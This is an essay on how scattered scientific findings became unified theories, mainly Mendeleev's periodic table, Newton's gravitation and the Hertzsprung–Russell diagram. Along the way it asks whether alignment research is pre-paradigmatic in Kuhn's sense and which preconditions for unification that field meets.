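# How scattered scientific findings were unified into theory, and what alignment research has and lacks by comparison

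## What it means to unify scattered findings

A theory unifies scientific findings when it connects results that researchers had treated as separate, so that each bears on the others. Isaac Newton's theory of gravitation unified the fall of a stone with the orbit of the Moon, and James Clerk Maxwell's equations unified electricity, magnetism and light. Most results in most sciences have no such connection, so learning one does not help a researcher understand another.

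A chemist in the 1860s could have listed facts about the sixty or so known elements, such as the atomic weights of zinc (65) and arsenic (75), or the ratio of two metal atoms to three oxygen atoms in aluminium's oxide. Every entry could have been correct without suggesting that an element was missing. The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the elements in rows by atomic weight and in columns by chemical similarity, and in *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements* (1871) he used the table to describe a metal that nobody had seen. Two places between zinc and arsenic were empty, and the element that belonged in aluminium's column would have an atomic weight of about 68. Zinc has an atomic volume (atomic weight divided by density) of 9 and arsenic one of 14, so Mendeleev estimated 11.5 for the missing metal. Dividing 68 by 11.5 gives a density of roughly 6. In 1875 the French chemist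 Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium, which fits the empty place and has a density of 5.91 grams per cubic centimetre, according to Wikipedia's *Mendeleev's predicted elements*.

### Classification, summary and reduction

A classification orders things by their properties and need not explain the order. Mendeleev distinguished artificial systems, which sort the elements by a few chosen characteristics (such as metals against non-metals), from natural ones, which group them by many characteristics at once. His own system was natural in this sense, and chemists could use it to make predictions, but it came without an explanation. In an 1889 lecture also titled *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements*, Mendeleev pointed to three predicted elements that chemists had since found, yet admitted that nobody understood the reason for the law. He compared it with gravitation, whose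 cause remained unknown after two centuries. It is probably fairest to call the table a classification that allowed predictions much as a unifying theory would, decades before physicists supplied the theory.

A summary or review does less, because it condenses results but leaves them as independent as they were. One test of unification is whether a reader could recover a missing finding from the others. This is generally impossible with a review article, but Mendeleev's table allows it, at least roughly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Science* (2007) describes a similar idea from the philosopher Wayne Myrvold, in which a hypothesis *h* unifies two phenomena *p* and *q* to the degree that, given *h*, learning *p* changes the probability of *q*. The densities of zinc and arsenic are evidence about the density of the metal between them for someone who accepts the periodic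 law, but not for someone who has only a list of densities.

Reduction is the derivation of one theory from another. On the standard account, from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, the terms of the two theories must connect (connectability), and the laws of the reduced theory must then follow by deduction (derivability). Optics reduces to electromagnetism in roughly this way. Physicists identify light with electromagnetic waves, and the laws of reflection and refraction follow from the equations for those waves. Reduction is a strong form of unification, and many unifications fall short of it. Early in the twentieth century, biologists who studied cells and biologists who bred plants and flies joined their results by locating genes on chromosomes. This made breeding ratios relevant to the study of chromosome movements, and the reverse, but it did not reduce genetics to cell biology. The Stanford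 Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the wider category that includes such cases "connective unity" and treats reductive unity as the more specific ideal.

### Regularities and the theories that explain them

A quantitative regularity is a stable numerical relation between measured quantities, known before anyone can explain it. Johannes Kepler found one in 1618. If *T* is the time a planet takes to orbit the Sun, in years, and *a* is its average distance from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance, then *T*² = *a*³. Jupiter takes 11.86 years at a distance of 5.20, so both sides of the equation are about 141. Kepler could not satisfactorily explain this relation, but Newton did in 1687. If the Sun, of mass *M*, pulls on a planet with a force that falls off as the square of the distance, the planet's acceleration is *GM*/*r*², where *G* is a constant of nature. A body moving in a circle of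 radius *r* needs an acceleration of 4π²*r*/*T*². Setting the two equal gives *T*² = (4π²/*GM*) *r*³, which is Kepler's rule for a circular orbit.

The derivation also shows that the constant in Kepler's rule depends on the mass of the central body, so the moons of Jupiter must obey the same rule with a different constant. The same force must also act near the ground. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as a falling stone is, so its acceleration should be about 60², or 3,600, times smaller, and it is. Kepler's rule did not apply to falling stones. William Whewell, a nineteenth-century philosopher of science, used the word consilience for this extension of a hypothesis to a class of facts it was not framed to explain. Newton's theory is also more than a restatement of Kepler's rule because it corrects the rule. It implies that the planets pull on one another, which makes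 Kepler's rule slightly wrong.

### Four candidate preconditions

Newton had Kepler's numbers to work from, and it is tempting to conclude that every unification needs something of the kind. The same thought suggests itself about other ingredients that turn up in the famous cases. Four of them are worth separating:

- Quantitative regularities. A field has one if different groups, measuring afresh, keep finding the same relation with the same numbers in it.
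- Instruments, meaning devices or techniques that bring something previously out of reach under observation. A field has one if researchers who disagree about theory nonetheless accept what it shows as data.
- Agreed measurements, or quantities whose unit and procedure are shared. A field has them if a reader can set one laboratory's figure beside another's and compare the two directly.
- Bridging concepts, ideas that let researchers restate results from one field in another field's terms and test them there. A field has one if a finding on one side leads to a prediction on the other side that could turn out false.

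A bridging concept is looser than the bridge principles Nagel required, which link terms that apply to exactly the same things. It only has to let us use one finding to derive a testable consequence for another.

The four ingredients are hypotheses. An ingredient was not necessary if scientists achieved a unification without it, and not sufficient if a field had it and its results stayed apart. The evidence is biased because historians write mostly about unifications that worked, and a feature common to all of those might also be common to failed attempts. Cybernetics is a useful case because it is one of the failures. Its founders in the 1940s believed that the concept of feedback could join the study of machines, animals and societies, but the enterprise broke apart.

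### Kuhn's picture of early science

*The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, gives the best-known account of a field before its members have much in common. In the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn uses "paradigm" for a concrete scientific achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that draws researchers away from competing approaches and leaves them plenty of problems to solve. A field without such an achievement is pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its members lack shared problems, methods and standards of success.

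Kuhn argued that in that condition, all the facts that might bear on a subject seem about equally relevant, so people collect whatever is easiest to find. The natural histories of heat that Francis Bacon and his successors compiled in the seventeenth century listed heating by mixture, which later proved revealing, alongside the warmth of dung heaps, which was too complicated for any theory of the time. Such collections also left out important details. Almost none of the early accounts of electricity mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again. Observers thought the bounce was a mechanical effect, but it was electrical repulsion.

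Facts gathered this way support many interpretations, and different schools form around these interpretations. Kuhn writes that in the first half of the eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. Some took attraction and the generation of charge by friction as basic and explained repulsion as a kind of rebound. Others thought attraction and repulsion were equally basic. A third group started from conduction and pictured electricity as a fluid running through conductors. Several of its members had the idea of bottling the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did more than any other argument to win electricians over to his theory, although the theory never accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. Once electricians had largely stopped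 arguing about fundamentals, they could build special equipment and study selected effects in detail.

The Leyden jar came out of a partial theory, which counts against the view that a field must acquire instruments and agreed methods first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* makes the general point that when researchers agree on an impressive solution, they tend to adopt its procedures and instruments too. If Kuhn is right, some supposed preconditions of unification may be effects of it, and only the order of events in particular cases can show which.

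A field can also have a paradigm without having unified its results. Kuhn lists Antoine Lavoisier's *Chemistry*, published in 1789, among the works that gave a science its problems and methods. Chemists then worked productively for eighty years, but at the end of that time the elements were still, in the words of Mendeleev's lecture, "mere fragmentary, incidental facts in Nature". The term "pre-paradigmatic" describes a lack of agreement among researchers, but a field's results can be scattered even when its members agree about nearly everything.

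### Whether alignment research is pre-paradigmatic

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. People who work on it often call it pre-paradigmatic. *Pre-paradigmatic*, by Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, gives the usual reason, that researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. Even the meaning of "alignment" is unsettled. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes subfields that share this and other terms but differ in motivation and scope. A newcomer may need to know who wrote a piece of work, and which school the author belongs to, to understand its purpose. Kuhn found something similar in optics before Newton, when each author felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations.

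*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) provides a little quantitative evidence about shared standards. Navaie coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study (a deliberate attempt by outsiders to make a system fail) of its central claim. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers that cite such checks is 0 to 27.8%. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations or remaining risks in substance. Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in the field. That may well be true, but the count is weak evidence for it, because one person did the coding and a paper that announces a new result can seldom cite a replication of it. A sample from a settled science might also score low for the second reason.

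Some alignment researchers dispute the label, mainly because Kuhn was writing about sciences that try to understand nature, whereas alignment researchers are trying to get a powerful and safe AI system built. On this view the field is closer to engineering, and its members agree fairly well on the goal but disagree about how to reach it. Dovetail, which uses the label, accepts part of this, saying that there is a generally agreed cluster of problems. Kuhn's own text also supports the objection. He observed that specialist journals and societies usually appear when a science gets its first paradigm, but exempted medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet an outside social need. Alignment research looks a good deal like those fields, so its workshops and journals are poor evidence of a paradigm.

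Another objection is that Kuhn's scheme rests on case histories that nobody has turned into a systematic test. Applying one label to the whole field is also open to objection. Interpretability, the study of what a neural network's internal computations represent and do, has had working systems to experiment on for years and may fit the scheme better than the rest of alignment research. Some researchers accept the label but think their colleagues draw the wrong lesson from it. They argue that if the field lacks a paradigm, its members should not expect to get one by explaining their frameworks to each other at greater length. Franklin prevailed because he could explain the Leyden jar, and the equivalent for alignment would be solving a problem that researchers of rival schools already regard as important.

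The dispute is partly about what kind of enterprise alignment research is, and historical cases cannot settle that. They can help answer two narrower questions that don't depend on it. What conditions allowed scientists to unify scattered findings in the past? Which of those conditions does alignment research meet in late 2026?

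## The periodic table of the elements

Mendeleev was one of several chemists who proposed periodic tables in the 1860s. All of them relied on atomic weights, the masses of atoms relative to one another. Chemists at the time could not weigh individual atoms, so they measured the mass of each element in a sample of a compound and calculated atomic weights by assuming a formula for the compound.

### Atomic weights and assumed formulas

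Suppose a compound contains *x* atoms of element A for every *y* atoms of element B, and a chemist finds masses *m*(A) and *m*(B) in a sample. The ratio of the atomic weights is then

weight of A / weight of B = [*m*(A) / *m*(B)] × (*y* / *x*).

Chemists could measure the weight of each element in a compound, but they had to guess the compound's formula. *Elements and Atoms*, from Le Moyne College, gives the example of magnesium oxide, which is 60% magnesium and 40% oxygen by weight. If an oxygen atom weighs 16, a magnesium atom weighs 24 if the formula is MgO, 12 if it is Mg₂O and 48 if it is MgO₂. More careful weighing could not show which formula was right.

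Oxygen's weight raised the same problem. John Dalton, who revived the atomic theory in the early nineteenth century, set hydrogen at 1, assumed that water contained one atom of each element, and arrived at 7 for oxygen. Better analyses give 8 grams of oxygen to 1 of hydrogen, so oxygen's weight is 8 if water is HO, as Dalton assumed, and 16 if it is H₂O. Chemists worked out many other weights from oxides, so the choice of formula affected much of the list.

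Some chemists tried to avoid the guess by using equivalents, the masses of different elements that combine with the same mass of oxygen. Thirty-nine grams of potassium and 20 grams of calcium are equivalent because each combines with 8 grams of oxygen. Chemists could measure equivalents without knowing a compound's formula, but equivalent masses can contain different numbers of atoms. Potassium oxide has two metal atoms for each oxygen atom and calcium oxide has one, so 20 grams of calcium contains half as many atoms as 39 grams of potassium. Since chemists often used "equivalent" and "atomic weight" interchangeably, calcium could be listed as 20 in one book and 40 in another.

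### Cannizzaro and the Karlsruhe congress

Amedeo Avogadro had published the solution in 1811, when he proposed that equal volumes of gas at the same temperature and pressure contain equal numbers of molecules. If he was right, chemists could compare the weights of molecules by weighing equal volumes of gas. In 1858 the Italian chemist Stanislao Cannizzaro published a pamphlet that answered the old objections to Avogadro's hypothesis and used it to build a consistent set of atomic weights.

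Oxygen shows how the method works. A hydrogen molecule is given a weight of 2, because a molecule of hydrogen chloride contains half as much hydrogen. Steam is 9 times as dense as hydrogen, so a water molecule weighs 18, and eight-ninths of that, or 16, is oxygen. Carbon monoxide is 14 times as dense as hydrogen, so its molecule weighs 28, of which 16 is again oxygen. A carbon dioxide molecule weighs 44, of which 32 is oxygen. Oxygen appears only in multiples of 16, so its atomic weight is 16, and water must contain two hydrogen atoms. Dalton had to assume a formula for water, but this method derives one from measurements.

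More than 100 chemists met at Karlsruhe in 1860 to seek agreement on atomic weights and even on the meaning of "atom" and "molecule", but they adjourned without reaching any. The participants took home Cannizzaro's pamphlet, however, and chemists accepted it almost universally within a very few years, according to Le Moyne College. Persuasion thus led chemists to agree on measurements, while electricians later reached agreement on theirs largely through committees.

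Mendeleev was at Karlsruhe, and in the 1889 lecture Mendeleev argued that only Cannizzaro's weights could have led to the periodic law. The example he gave uses two families of metals:

| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alkali metals | potassium 39 | rubidium 85 | caesium 133 |
| Alkaline earths, atomic weights | calcium 40 | strontium 87 | barium 137 |
| Alkaline earths, equivalents | calcium 20 | strontium 43.5 | barium 68.5 |

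By atomic weight, each alkaline earth metal comes just after an alkali metal and is 1, 2 or 4 units heavier. By equivalent weight, it is 19, 41.5 or 64.5 units lighter than that alkali metal, and calcium ends up beside fluorine (19). Equivalents halve the weight of every member of the calcium family, so the proportions within the family stay the same. Chemists who used equivalents could therefore find many regularities within families, such as the steps of 16 from lithium (7) to sodium (23) to potassium (39), and still miss the relation between one family and the next.

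Mendeleev named three bodies of data without which nobody could have discovered the law: the settled atomic weights, those family regularities, and new work on rare elements. Henry Roscoe's research on vanadium, for instance, showed that it resembled both phosphorus and chromium. This gave chemists reason to place vanadium (atomic weight 51) beside chromium (52), just as phosphorus (31) stands beside sulphur (32). Roscoe had also corrected vanadium's atomic weight. An older figure of 137, still in use in 1864, came from a chemist who had mistaken vanadium's oxide for the metal.

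Others had come close by then, and Mendeleev thought they had lacked only boldness. Alexandre-Émile Béguyer de Chancourtois, a French geologist, wound the list of elements around a cylinder in 1862 so that similar ones fell on vertical lines. The English chemist John Newlands announced a "law of octaves" in 1865, in which properties recur at every eighth element. Mendeleev thought chemists ignored both schemes because they compared only elements they already considered alike, and the idea of a relation among all the elements was foreign to them. Newlands's scheme also put cobalt and nickel with fluorine and chlorine, and sometimes put two elements in one place, which made its good matches look accidental too.

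Mendeleev had a stake in this account, as Newlands was still disputing the credit. Carmen Giunta, a chemist who annotated Mendeleev's lecture, offers a plainer explanation for the French case. The journal printed the paper without the diagram, and the scheme mixed the elements with oxides, acids and alloys.

### What chemists could have seen in the 1840s

If Mendeleev was right, the periodic system could hardly have come before the 1860s. Leal, Llanos and colleagues (2022), in *The expansion of chemical space in 1826 and in the 1840s*, tested this by computer. They took 11,356 substances that chemists had reported by 1868, which together contained 60 elements, from a database that includes the major nineteenth-century handbooks.

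The researchers measured the similarity of two elements by comparing the formulas of their known compounds. For bromine and chlorine, they replaced each element's symbol with X, so that NaBr and NaCl both became NaX. The similarity of bromine to chlorine was the share of bromine's formulas that also occurred among chlorine's, which by 1869 was 344 out of 659, or 0.52. The similarity of chlorine to bromine was only 349 out of 1,556, or 0.22, because chemists knew many more compounds of chlorine. For each year from 1800 on, the researchers kept only each element's strongest similarity, including ties, and looked at how the pattern changed. It settled in two steps, in 1826 and between 1835 and 1845. About 80% of the similarities found in that second period had been present since 1826 and lasted until 1860.

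That analysis uses modern formulas, which nobody had in 1840. Leal and colleagues rescaled the formulas to approximate what a chemist would have written under various historical sets of atomic weights. Under Dalton's weights, for example, iron oxide changes from Fe₂O₃ to FeO₃. They then counted how many of the 1868 similarities each set recovered, as a percentage of the number that modern weights recover from the same compounds. They also counted false leads, the similarities that had disappeared by 1868.

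| Atomic weights | 1868 similarities recovered | Similarities found that did not last |
|---|---|---|
| Dalton, 1810 | about 10% | 93% |
| Berzelius, 1826 | 60% | 73% |
| Gmelin, 1843 | about 78% | about 40% |
| Mendeleev, 1869 | 83% | 6% |

The 1843 weights of Leopold Gmelin, who compiled one of the handbooks, do nearly as well as Mendeleev's on the first count. Leal and colleagues conclude that chemists could have recognised the main features of the system in the 1840s, and that Mendeleev and others gave Karlsruhe too much credit. This conclusion is less secure because two in five of the similarities found with Gmelin's weights were spurious, and a chemist in 1843 had no way of knowing which ones. The method is also better at finding families than at showing how they line up, which was the point of Mendeleev's calcium example. The researchers did compare the order of the elements under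 different sets of weights and found more than 80% agreement throughout, but the effect of halving one family's weights could easily fall within the remaining 20%.

Still, most of the pattern seems to have been present about 25 years before anyone published it in full. The researchers don't explain the delay but suggest its causes were partly social. One possible cause is that chemists hadn't agreed on atomic weights. Gmelin's list was one of several, and a chemist who noticed a pattern in it could not be sure that another list would show it too. By one historian's count, six people discovered the periodic system independently in the 1860s, which would be an odd coincidence if Karlsruhe had changed nothing. But chemists also had new elements to work with by then. Two of the six metals in Mendeleev's own example, rubidium and caesium, were unknown until Robert Bunsen and Gustav Kirchhoff found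 them with the spectroscope in 1860 and 1861. It's hard to say how much the agreed weights contributed and how much the new elements did.

### Predictions that succeeded and failed

Mendeleev's first published tables, in 1869, had question marks at atomic weights 45, 68 and 70. His stated method for estimating a property of an element was to average the values for its four neighbours in the table. Selenium's neighbours are sulphur above (atomic weight 32), tellurium below (127.5), arsenic to the left (75) and bromine to the right (80). Their average is 78.6, close to selenium's accepted value of 79. Mendeleev did not always follow this method. Scerri and Worrall (2001) calculate in *Prediction and the Periodic Table* that it gives 70.9 for gallium, but Mendeleev published "about 69" without explaining the difference.

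Chemists found the three elements in 1875, 1879 and 1886. The predictions about them were a mixture of close hits and clear misses:

| Element and property | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium, atomic weight | 68 | 69.2 |
| Gallium, density (g/cm³) | about 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Gallium, melting point | between indium (about 155 °C) and aluminium (660 °C) | 30 °C |
| Scandium, atomic weight | 45 | 44.6 |
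| Scandium, precipitated by hydrogen sulphide | yes | no |
| Germanium, atomic weight | 70, later 72 | 72 |
| Germanium, density of the oxide (g/cm³) | 4.7 | 4.703 |
| Germanium, melting | only at very high temperatures | about 950 °C |

Lecoq de Boisbaudran, who discovered gallium, was unaware of Mendeleev's prediction when he first measured its density as 4.7. After learning of Mendeleev's figure, he realised that sodium had contaminated his sample, and he measured 5.9 with a purer one.

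Mendeleev also used the table to correct the atomic weights of known elements. Chemists had assigned beryllium a weight of about 13.5 because they assumed its oxide was Be₂O₃. The table had no free place at 13.5, but it had one at 9, between lithium and boron, and the same analyses give 9 if the oxide is BeO. The question stayed open for years, until Lars Fredrik Nilson and Otto Pettersson, who had favoured the higher figure, weighed the vapour of beryllium chloride, applied Avogadro's hypothesis and got the lower one. Mendeleev also doubled uranium's weight from 120 to 240, and later chemists accepted the change.

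Mendeleev was wrong about the atomic weight of tellurium. Its chemistry puts it with sulphur and selenium, one place before iodine, but its accepted weight was 128 and iodine's was about 127. He inferred that tellurium's true weight must lie between 123 and 126, and in 1889 he reported that Bohuslav Brauner had remeasured it and found a value near 125. Later chemists rejected that result. The modern figure is 127.6, so tellurium is heavier than iodine. Brauner's expectations may have influenced his result, and the episode is a reason for caution about confirmations by people who know what number they are supposed to find.

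Beyond his three famous predictions, Mendeleev's record is mixed. Stewart (2018), in *Mendeleev's predictions*, lists five more successes, including technetium and francium, which Mendeleev had mentioned without much elaboration. Five other predicted elements do not exist as he described them. He placed all five where the lanthanides, about fifteen very similar metals, should have gone, because his table had no proper room for them. In old age he added two elements lighter than hydrogen, neither of which exists. One was supposed to be the substance of the ether, and he estimated its atomic weight at 0.17. In total, he had eight successes and seven failures. Stewart argues that the five failures involving the lanthanide region should count as one mistake because they share a cause, which seems fair. Even so, a success rate that depends this much on how one counts is poor support for the idea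 that the periodic law worked every time.

### Whether prediction or accommodation won acceptance

The case has become a standard example in an old dispute about evidence. A theory predicts a fact if nobody had verified it when the theory was constructed, and accommodates it if it was already known. Predictivism is the view that predicted facts support a theory more strongly than accommodated ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell thought that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance, and Mill replied that such successes impress mainly the ignorant.

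The philosophers Patrick Maher and Peter Lipton used Mendeleev to support predictivism. They argued that chemists were unimpressed when he fitted some sixty known elements into a table, but changed their minds when two new ones, gallium and scandium, were discovered. As evidence, they cited the Davy Medal, which the Royal Society gave Mendeleev in 1882, after both discoveries. People tell a similar story about the omega-minus, a particle that physicists predicted in the 1960s from a gap in a pattern.

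Scerri and Worrall found that the text of the award did not mention any new element and praised the "marvellous regularity" among known ones. The Society also split the medal between Mendeleev and the German chemist Lothar Meyer, who had essentially the same table and had predicted no elements from it. The medal is therefore little if any evidence for predictivism. Scerri and Worrall also reinterpreted a survey by the historian Stephen Brush, who had found that journals mentioned the periodic law much more often after the discovery of gallium. Of the 197 articles Brush counted, 132 did not mention the confirmed predictions. This is weaker evidence against predictivism, since authors do not always explain what convinced them.

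Scerri and Worrall propose that how much a fact supports a theory depends on whether someone adjusted the theory to fit it, not on when the fact was discovered. If someone did, the fact gives the underlying theory no extra support, but a known fact that follows without adjustment counts for as much as a new one. On this view, gallium would have been just as good evidence if de Boisbaudran had found it in 1868.

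The test case is argon, which Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay announced in 1895 and which nobody had predicted. Its density gave a molecular weight of about 40. A gas made of single atoms should store heat only in their movement from place to place, not in their rotation, so its specific heat at constant pressure should be about 1.67 times its specific heat at constant volume. Rayleigh and Ramsay obtained 1.66. Argon's molecules were therefore probably single atoms with an atomic weight of about 40, but the periodic table had no gap there between potassium and calcium. Mendeleev suggested that the gas was really nitrogen in molecules of three atoms. Few people accepted this, because the only reason to believe it was that it would save the table. Others were prepared to give up the table. The physicist Arthur Rücker called the periodic law an empirical one with no foundation in dynamics.

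Chemists eventually added a new column between the halogens (fluorine, chlorine and their relatives) and the alkali metals. This change could be tested further, so it was more than an adjustment to fit the facts. Helium, krypton and xenon had to fit the same column without disturbing the rest of the table, and they did. Ramsay also noticed a gap in the column for a gas of atomic weight about 20, between fluorine and sodium, and in 1898 he and Morris Travers found neon. Mendeleev called the outcome a "glorious confirmation". Scerri and Worrall conclude that accommodating argon supported the table as much as predicting gallium did.

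Argon is a less clear test than this suggests. Rayleigh and Ramsay gave its weight as 39.9, above potassium's 39.1, so sorting by weight puts the two in the wrong order. Mendeleev's 1904 table lists argon's weight as 38. The accommodation of argon also came with a successful prediction, neon, so it is difficult to tell whether chemists were responding to the accommodation or the prediction.

Some critics think that Scerri and Worrall give prediction too little credit. Schindler (2014), in *Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table*, argues that the corrected atomic weights were predictions too, because nobody knew beforehand what the new measurements would show. Mendeleev himself ranked the result for beryllium with the discovery of scandium. Schindler thinks the table was attractive from the start because it related every element to one quantity, and that the successful predictions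 showed this coherence was real. By contrast, Akeroyd (2010), in *The philosophical significance of Mendeleev's successful predictions of the properties of gallium*, presents evidence that the discoverers of gallium and scandium had expected such elements from triads, an older scheme that grouped similar elements in threes. If so, the two discoveries were not independent support for Mendeleev's law.

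The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Scerri, in *Response to Barnes's critique of Scerri and Worrall*, says the aim was only to show that accommodation mattered about as much as prediction, and Schindler does not claim the predictions would have impressed anyone if the table had not already fit the known elements. Probably the most useful point is Pulkkinen's, in *The Value of Completeness*, that Mendeleev had to accommodate the known elements before he could predict anything. This is because a gap is visible only in a table that is otherwise nearly full.

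### Moseley's law and the electron

Ordering the elements by atomic weight left two problems that better measurements made worse. Some pairs were in the wrong order, namely argon and potassium, tellurium and iodine, and cobalt and nickel. The steps in weight between neighbours were also irregular, so nobody could tell from the weights how many elements were missing. In Mendeleev's 1904 table, for example, calcium, scandium, titanium, vanadium and chromium have weights of 40.1, 44.1, 48.1, 51.4 and 52.1.

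In 1913 the English physicist Henry Moseley solved both problems with X-rays. He bombarded samples of different elements with electrons and used a crystal to spread out the X-rays they gave off, much as a prism spreads light. Each element produced a few sharp lines. For the strongest line, the frequency *ν* followed a simple rule,

*ν* = ¾ *cR* (*Z* − 1)²,

where *c* is the speed of light, *R* is the Rydberg constant (already familiar from the spectrum of hydrogen) and *Z* is a whole number that goes up by one from each element to the next. Moseley identified *Z*, the atomic number, with the positive charge on the atom's nucleus. To find it, one divides the frequency by ¾*cR*, takes the square root and adds 1. The square root is about 19 for calcium and 21 for titanium, so exactly one element lies between them, and that element is scandium. It is 26 for cobalt and 27 for nickel, which puts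 cobalt first although it is slightly heavier. In the same way argon (18) comes before potassium (19), and tellurium (52) before iodine (53). Mendeleev had put tellurium in the right place and drawn the wrong conclusion about its weight. Atomic weight had worked as well as it did because it usually rises with atomic number, but it also depends on the mix of isotopes, atoms of one element with different masses, in the samples found on Earth.

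The structure of the atom explained the columns. A neutral atom has as many electrons as its atomic number, and quantum theory allows only a limited number of them in each shell around the nucleus. The inner electrons take little part in chemical reactions, so an element's behaviour depends mostly on the outer ones. Lithium, sodium and potassium form similar compounds because each has one outer electron. The physics left most of the classification as it was. In *The six stages of the convergence of the periodic system*, Bran, Stadler and colleagues (2023) find that about 80% of the similarities in the late nineteenth-century system remain today. However, Scerri and Worrall note that nobody has yet given the periodic law an exact mathematical form, and that chemists have not quite reduced it to quantum mechanics.

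## Stellar spectra and the Hertzsprung–Russell diagram

Like chemists, astronomers had a useful classification long before they could explain it. They began sorting stars by their spectra in the 1860s but could not explain the order of the classes until the 1920s. By then they had also found that a star's class is related to its luminosity, and had explained this relation with an incorrect theory of how stars age.

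### The Harvard classes

A prism spreads starlight into a band of colours, or spectrum, crossed by dark lines. The lines appear because atoms in the star's outer layers absorb light at particular wavelengths. Kirchhoff and Bunsen showed around 1860 that each element has its own set of lines, so astronomers can use a star's spectrum to identify elements in it. The philosopher Auguste Comte had written in 1835 that nobody would ever learn what stars were made of (Hearnshaw, 2010, *Auguste Comte's Blunder*).

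The Italian astronomer Angelo Secchi examined the spectra of at least 4,000 stars in the 1860s. He put most of them in three classes: white or blue stars with strong hydrogen lines, yellow stars like the Sun with many narrow lines from metals, and red stars with broad dark bands. Secchi had to work by eye, one star at a time. From 1885 Edward Pickering, the director of Harvard College Observatory, put a large prism in front of a telescope and photographed the spectra of many stars on a single glass plate. Photography made large catalogues practical and let astronomers return to the same spectra decades later with new questions.

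Williamina Fleming did most of the work on Harvard's first catalogue, which appeared in 1890 and covered 10,351 stars. She divided Secchi's classes into smaller ones, lettered A to N. *Harvard College Observatory*, a history guide from the American Institute of Physics, quotes her colleague Annie Jump Cannon, who later called this classification "purely empirical". Fleming had sorted the spectra by appearance, without trying to express temperature or age.

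In 1901 Cannon dropped most of the letters and put the rest in the order O, B, A, F, G, K, M, which runs from blue stars to red ones. According to *Spectral classification* (Maíz Apellániz, Negueruela and Caballero, 2024), she could place O first because Harvard's station in Peru had photographed many O stars in the southern sky. Cannon also added numbers for intermediate steps, so the Sun, now classed as G2, is two-tenths of the way from G to K. The *Henry Draper Catalogue*, published between 1918 and 1924, classified 225,300 stars.

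Other astronomers, including Norman Lockyer in Britain and Hermann Vogel in Germany, had rival schemes. In August 1910 Pickering proposed a committee to find one that everybody could accept. Its members did much of their talking on a train from Boston to California, where an international union for solar research was about to meet, and also sent out a questionnaire. Jarrell (2010), in *The 1910 Solar Conference and Cooperation in Stellar Spectroscopy*, calls the exercise "a high-level form of housekeeping". The union endorsed Harvard's scheme that year and adopted it provisionally at Bonn in 1913. Its successor, the International Astronomical Union, made it official in 1922. Astronomers had begun to agree on the scheme before they knew what physical quantity it tracked.

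### From apparent brightness to luminosity

A star may look faint because it gives off little light or because it is far away. Astronomers can tell which if they know its parallax, the small shift in its apparent position as the Earth moves around the Sun. If *p* is half the total yearly shift, in seconds of arc, the distance in light-years is 3.26/*p*. Light spreads out over a sphere, so if we receive power *F* per unit area from a star at distance *d*, its luminosity is *L* = 4π*d*²*F*.

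Astronomers usually express brightness in magnitudes, where a difference of 5 means a factor of 100 and lower numbers are brighter. Absolute magnitude *M* is the magnitude a star would have at a distance of about 32 light-years. If its apparent magnitude is *m*, then

*M* = *m* + 5 + 5 log₁₀ *p*.

For example, a star of apparent magnitude 10 with a parallax of 0.01 arcseconds has an absolute magnitude of 10 + 5 − 10 = 5, which makes it about as luminous as the Sun.

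Few stars had good parallaxes. In *Relations Between the Spectra and Other Characteristics of the Stars*, the American astronomer Henry Norris Russell (1912) counted barely 500 known distances among hundreds of thousands of catalogued stars. He warned that visible stars are a biased sample. If space contained 100 stars like the Sun for every star 100 times as luminous, the luminous ones would still outnumber the others by 10 to 1 among stars visible to the naked eye, because we can see them 10 times as far away and hence in 1,000 times the volume. Fortunately, astronomers had mostly measured parallaxes for stars that move quickly across the sky, which tend to be close to us whatever their luminosity.

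### Giants and dwarfs

The first evidence of the relation between class and luminosity came from a classification scheme that most astronomers rejected. Antonia Maury, also at Harvard, published it in 1897. She sorted stars into 22 groups and, within each group, distinguished them by the appearance of their spectral lines. She used the letter c for stars with unusually sharp lines. Only 35 of her 649 stars were of this type or close to it.

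The Danish astronomer Ejnar Hertzsprung, then working as a photochemist, investigated these stars in 1905. They were too far away for reliable parallaxes, so he used their proper motions, or drift across the sky, which generally appears slower for more distant stars. The sharp-lined stars drifted very little for their brightness, which meant they were distant and therefore extremely luminous. Hertzsprung published this in a journal of scientific photography, where few astronomers noticed it. *The Critical Importance of Russell's Diagram* (Gingerich, 2013) quotes a 1908 letter in which Hertzsprung complained to Pickering about schemes that ignored Maury's distinction. He compared their users to a zoologist who had learned to tell whales from fish but still classified them together.

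The scheme that became the standard let astronomers compare hundreds of thousands of stars, but it left out the distinction that had led to the discovery. Astronomers did not add a widely used luminosity class until the 1940s.

In 1911 Hertzsprung published graphs of brightness against colour for two star clusters, the Pleiades and the Hyades. All the stars in a cluster are at about the same distance, so their apparent magnitudes could stand in for absolute ones. Russell had been working separately on the same relation, with many more measured distances, and by 1912 he credited Hertzsprung with finding it first. Most of his stars belonged to a series in which the redder ones were fainter. Their average absolute magnitudes were:

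| Class | Stars with parallaxes | Stars in clusters | Russell's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| G | 5.4 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| K | 6.6 | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| M | 9.7 | none | 9.3 |

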